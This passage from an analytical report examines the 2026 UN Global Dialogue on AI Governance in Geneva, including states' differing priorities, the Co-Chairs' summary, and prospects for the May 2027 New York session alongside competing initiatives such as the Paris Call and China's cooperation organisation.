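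Everyone supported wider access. The Group of 77 wanted it to be a permanent part of international cooperation, with reliable financing for developing countries. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, presented it as something American companies could supply through bilateral deals. The EU talked about expanding its own supercomputers and offered to share its experience of regulation, but did not mention capacity-building in developing countries. Britain cited its support for 13 AI labs and for tools in more than 40 African languages.

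Smaller states wanted more than access. The Maldives, with about half a million people on scattered islands, wanted local capability "rather than permanent dependency". At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands said AI companies had arrived before local people had the training to work for them, so outsiders took the jobs (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

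Countries disagreed more about the order of priorities. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said that countries without scale have to meet the same high standards as others, and so must take unacceptable risks or fall behind. The EU takes almost the opposite view, that safeguards have to come early because people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

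Indonesia's record suggests that the gap is smaller than the slogan implies. Its government delays children's accounts on high-risk platforms until the age of 16, and the minister said that platforms had deactivated five million accounts in five months. So Indonesia is willing to regulate, and presumably objects less to regulation than to standards that other countries write for it.

Strickland's speech contained none of the administration's usual attacks on global governance. She did not mention the UN, the Dialogue or the Panel, although the transcript breaks off in the middle of her last sentence. She argued that voluntary cooperation is the only approach agile enough for AI security, because companies know the state of the technology and governments do not. Later that afternoon, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, started from the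 same fact but concluded that companies in a race cannot slow down by themselves and need international pressure. The Panel's evidence fits his argument better, since a government that relies entirely on a company's knowledge cannot check what the company tells it.

Countries could support both the American and UN approaches. El Salvador and the EU had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, in June. China invited delegates in its remarks to its AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization later in July.

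### Did the statements ignore human rights?

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, compares the written statements. It appeared on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The scholars report finding no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. The scholars conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

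They are right that the Group of 77's full text contains none of the three terms, but their conclusion is too strong. Uruguay, which read out the Group's statement, endorsed human rights law in its own. Group members India, Indonesia, Mozambique and Somalia also mentioned human rights when speaking for themselves. A joint text for more than 130 countries tends to leave out whatever some of them dislike, so it is a poor guide to each member's views. The Group also asked for respect for international law, which includes the human rights treaties its members have joined.

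Japan's omission is also weak evidence. Japan belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, whose 41 member countries called for AI governance based on human rights law in a statement timed for the session, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

The silence could still matter later. When states bargain over wording, the Group's common position will probably count for more than one minister's speech.

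### The clusters and the closing discussion

The first two clusters met at the same time on Monday afternoon, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so a delegate who came alone had to choose between the discussion of AI's implications and the one on AI divides. On the second afternoon, the leaders of the four discussions reported back to the plenary, and López gave them two minutes each.

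Officials also launched an expanded online directory of the UN's AI work that afternoon. They had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one body. Developing countries asking the UN for help therefore face a confusing number of separate programmes, in addition to any shortage of money.

The "Dialogue of Dialogues", the last discussion before the closing ceremony, was meant to connect the UN's work with that of other forums and organisations. Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, warned that principles without practice "can inspire false comfort". Smith reported Microsoft's estimate that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, against 15% in the South, and said the gap was growing. He called the UN's role indispensable, a position closer to that of most governments present than to that of the US government.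 Tallinn pointed out that governance works in yearly steps, although AI now changes every quarter.

### Complaints about the format

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had cautioned against reducing the session to "two days of scripted national statements". The session also included clusters and panels, but prepared speeches still filled much of the plenary, and time ran out before every government on the list had spoken. The chair apologised, and the organisers offered to publish written statements online, which would put countries' positions on record but would not let others reply in the room. The Group of 77 had praised the smaller preparatory sessions in May because they made exchange easier.

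Civil society groups were more troubled by what happened to their contributions. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" in its *Civil Society Read Out Report*. But it reported that participants at an event it helped to run in Geneva said the UN had not been transparent about how stakeholders' input shapes outcomes. They also wanted affected communities to have real influence instead of symbolic inclusion. The first complaint is hard to dismiss after 1,500 submissions, since a ranking of priorities shows contributors what others wrote but not whose proposals had any effect.

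Some people could not get to Geneva. According to Richardson, African representatives complained that high rates of visa refusal keep their experts out of global meetings, and one idea was an "AI passport". In April, the Group of 77 had already raised the need for travel support.

Business groups had a different complaint. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, had asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Group of 77 insisted that states stay at the centre, so the organisers could not satisfy both. The resolution favours states, because it reserves a segment for them and leaves any common understandings to them. Companies were still prominent, with Smith among the three keynote speakers in the closing discussion.

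The organisers mostly replied that the session was a beginning. Gill said that inclusion was not "a one-shot", and Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, called the session "an enormously encouraging start, but it's a start". That is a reasonable defence for a meeting the UN put together in under a year, but it doesn't explain why contributors cannot see how their submissions were used.

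### The Co-Chairs' summary

The Co-Chairs published their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the session. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
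- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

None of the four points includes a sum of money, a deadline or a task for a particular government, and none mentions the child safety pledge or the Global Fund by name. The fourth refers to identifying "areas of possible convergence", which implies that states have not yet agreed on how their approaches should fit together. It also describes the UN more cautiously than China, which called it the "main channel", or the Group of 77, which called it the "most legitimate" forum.

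Capacity appears in two of the four points, which matches the governments' ranking. Safety, the first choice of most other groups, has no point of its own. The Panel had explained on the first morning that nobody knows how to keep highly autonomous AI under control, but the areas of convergence contain nothing specific about testing or limiting such systems.

States did not negotiate the summary, so the United States never had to say whether it agreed with any of the four points. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

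## The New York session of May 2027 and what it could achieve

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassador of South Korea, as Co-Chairs.

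Their countries have very different stakes in AI. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with roughly 50,000 people, is the smallest UN member in the Americas. South Korea makes many of the world's memory chips, and its government wants it to become one of the top three AI powers, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). South Korea also belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, so Washington will probably listen to Cha more than to most ambassadors.

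The new Co-Chairs have about six and a half months between their appointment and the session. Their predecessors had just over eight months and an easier job. On 12 November, Williams and Cha were still shaping a roadmap, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At about the same time, the Dialogue's website carried a save-the-date notice but listed no consultations. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats had called for transparent timelines and predictable consultations in February, at a meeting Cha co-hosted.

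Nobody knows yet who will lead the UN in May 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council must recommend a successor, and any of its five permanent members can veto a candidate. The Council's tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, again produced no winner, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had the support of 11 of the 15 members, but two permanent members opposed her. Eight members supported Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and only one permanent member opposed her. Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if the post is empty on 1 January.

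The session can go ahead either way, because the Co-Chairs run it. But the Secretary-General arranges the staff, and Guterres's own proposals, such as the Global Fund for AI and the child safety pledge, will need a new sponsor.

### The common understandings

The Geneva session ended with a summary that no government had to accept. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, the second pair of Co-Chairs has the extra task of holding "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. For the first time in the Dialogue, governments have to agree on something. Companies and civil society groups can send contributions, which the Co-Chairs must take into account, but the consultations are between states.

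Whatever states agree in New York feeds into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly could copy parts of it into the text it adopts at the review, but that text would still be only a recommendation.

The review must take place in September 2027, as the Center on International Cooperation states, because the resolution places it in the Assembly's 82nd session, which does not open until that month. Tanner and colleagues instead have it coincide with the May session. Since the review comes later and paragraph 8 sets no deadline in May, the Co-Chairs could use the May session to test a draft and continue the consultations over the summer.

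They can start from the four areas of convergence in the Geneva summary. A text that repeats those would be easy to agree on but of little use. The first Co-Chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", and these are most of what a government would need to settle before acting.

The February meeting produced a more practical idea of where to begin. According to the United Nations Foundation, participants wanted a selective agenda and identified a lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods. If countries agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, they could compare their records, though the agreement would not oblige anyone to prevent such incidents.

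### If a major state objects

Resolution 79/325 does not specify what form the common understandings should take or whether they need consensus, so what follows is inference from how the General Assembly usually works.

The Co-Chairs will probably aim for consensus, in which case one determined delegation can hold up the text. The United States is the obvious candidate after its vote against the Panel in February 2026, but some members of the Group of 77 might also resist strong language on human rights, and the EU might refuse a text without it.

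If a country objects, the Co-Chairs could cut the disputed passages until no country does. They could also publish the text on their own authority, state that most countries support it and record which do not. The objector could not block this, but the result would be close to a second summary, since paragraph 8 calls for states to agree.

Supporters of a stronger text could instead introduce it as a draft resolution and let the Assembly vote. No country has a veto there, and the 117 to 2 result in February suggests that the United States would lose. But a vote would show publicly that the country with the most AI computing power rejects the outcome, and it could make the later decision on the Dialogue's future more contentious.

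A government that stays away from the consultations has less influence over them, because consensus depends on the objections that delegations raise. If no American delegate attends, the others could agree on a text, but the United States could still call for a vote once it reaches the Assembly in September.

Cutting the text seems the most likely course, because the Co-Chairs need to give the review something and a vague document is less embarrassing than a failed negotiation.

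### Does the Dialogue end after New York?

In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and gave no end date. Paragraph 6 sets the places and host events for 2026 and 2027 but uses the word "initially", which implies that more sessions will follow. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a closed discussion, which Brookings helped to convene in July 2026, said the Dialogue "is currently mandated to convene only once more", but the resolution's wording does not support this.

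The doubt comes from paragraph 12, which provides that the Assembly "may" decide at the review whether the terms of reference of both bodies continue. This wording allows a decision without requiring one, and if the Assembly does nothing, the yearly mandate in paragraph 5 is still there. An opponent could argue, however, that the bodies will lapse unless the Assembly decides to continue them. If the sessions keep alternating between the two cities, the 2028 session would be in Geneva.

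The participants were closer to the truth in practice. No session after New York has a date or a host event, and the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff. Donors may hesitate to pay for a third session before they know whether the Assembly wants one. The same participants said the Panel had a three-year remit, but three years is the term of its members, and the Panel has no end date either.

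### What people expect from New York

Some supporters value the Dialogue mainly because every country has a seat. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage over the G7 and the OECD is its universal membership and the legitimacy this brings. Countries outside those two groups did use the chance to contribute. More than half of the written suggestions before Geneva came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Diplomats at the February meeting wanted the Dialogue to build trust first and did not expect final answers quickly.

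Aneja and Gupta, who work at the research group Digital Futures Lab, think this is too little. They argue that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms long before Geneva, but that not enough has been done about them. Their objection will get stronger with each session. Attendance was a fair measure of success for a first meeting, but governments will soon want to know what they gain by taking part.

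Their main remedy is mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, which the Dialogue can't achieve because the General Assembly has no power to impose them on companies. They also suggest that the Dialogue help regulators with practical tools such as procurement standards and ways of reporting incidents. This is much more realistic, since a small country could adopt a procurement standard without waiting for a treaty.

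The Global Network Initiative's read-out report, produced by civil society coalitions, also calls for red lines against uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. These red lines would cover AI systems that enable lethal force, though many such systems are military and so outside the Dialogue's mandate. The report also asks for a working group on content authenticity, meaning ways to establish where an image, recording or text came from. The group would need funding and would have to deliver specific results before the New York session.

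Child protection may be the easiest subject for a concrete agreement. The Center on International Cooperation said the subject stood out among the recurring themes in the Geneva summary, and the Panel is preparing a brief on it. In June 2026 the G7, which includes the United States, called for AI systems suited to the user's age and for coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But an agreement could have little effect, because almost any government can promise to protect children without changing a law. It would also do nothing about the control of highly autonomous systems, which the Panel described as an unsolved problem.

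The legal scholars who wrote for EJIL: Talk! consider access to technology, together with the ability to govern it, the one recurring theme that fits the UN's development work and could produce commitments. But the countries asking for access cannot make commitments for those that control it. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. More than 150 countries have no such centres. A text on access will change little unless some of the owners offer computing power or money.

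Another proposal is to build the session around the Panel's evidence. In its November article, the Center on International Cooperation suggests that the Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations. This could help with factual questions, such as which testing methods work. It would help less with the dispute over whether to put capacity or safety first, because governments can accept the same evidence and still rank the two differently.

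Timing is also a problem, because the Panel presents its yearly report at the session itself, when the consultations should already be well advanced. The Co-Chairs may have to rely on the Panel's shorter thematic briefs, which are also due to cover the environment and the effectiveness of different governance instruments.

The most ambitious plan dates from January 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single agreement with six annexes that governments would negotiate over the first two sessions. The annexes would cover:

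- a common framework for testing the most advanced models;
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information;
- access to computing power, data and skills;
- minimum standards for governments' own use of AI;
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible;
- options for organising the many bodies that deal with AI.

The same paper describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", which is hard to reconcile with negotiating six annexes. That work did not begin in Geneva, and Williams and Cha cannot finish it by May. They could still choose one annex, perhaps the testing framework, and ask states to name it as a priority.

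Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for addressing AI risks is "already in our hands".

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian Co-Chair of the first session, had hoped for something larger still, saying that Geneva should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", as quoted by IT-Online. The phrase recalls the 1945 San Francisco conference, where 50 countries drafted and signed the UN Charter. That conference lasted two months and produced a binding treaty, with the United States as host and leading sponsor, whereas the Dialogue lasts two days and cannot adopt a treaty, and the United States opposes it. New York could come slightly closer to such a moment than Geneva did, since states will at least be working on a shared text.

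CSIS was more pessimistic. It wrote after the 2025 launch that the American rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. Commentators often conclude that without the United States, the Dialogue can agree only on the least ambitious positions that all its participants will accept.

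The absence of the United States reduces the value of a strong text, because most of the leading AI companies are subject to American law. A weak text is a separate problem, since a government that stays away cannot weaken the wording, and many of the arguments in Geneva were between governments that support the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation attributes lowest-common-denominator agreements to universal membership, so an American return might even make agreement harder.

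### Competing and overlapping efforts

One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra conductor, without creating new frameworks.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the closest thing to a rival institution. Speakers at the discussion noted that its 29 signatories include no Western countries and few African ones. They saw it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some suggested that China has so far done more for other countries' AI capacity through its open-source models.

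A much smaller group of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. It included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacks teeth. The text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The Geneva summary contains almost the same sentence, so governments evidently find this easy to agree on.

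*Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported in November that Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to take up international AI norms in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office named the plan the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it leaves out most of the countries the Dialogue was meant to bring in.

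Guterres's proposal overlaps most with the Dialogue. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Participants at the summit also proposed shared regional pools of the processors that AI systems run on, which would be a more specific answer to the demand for access than anything in the Geneva summary.

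The next day Guterres connected this plan to the Dialogue and the Panel. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he told the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. The common understandings would be an obvious place to start. Guterres's one-year deadline falls in late November 2027, about two months after the review is due to start, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep it.
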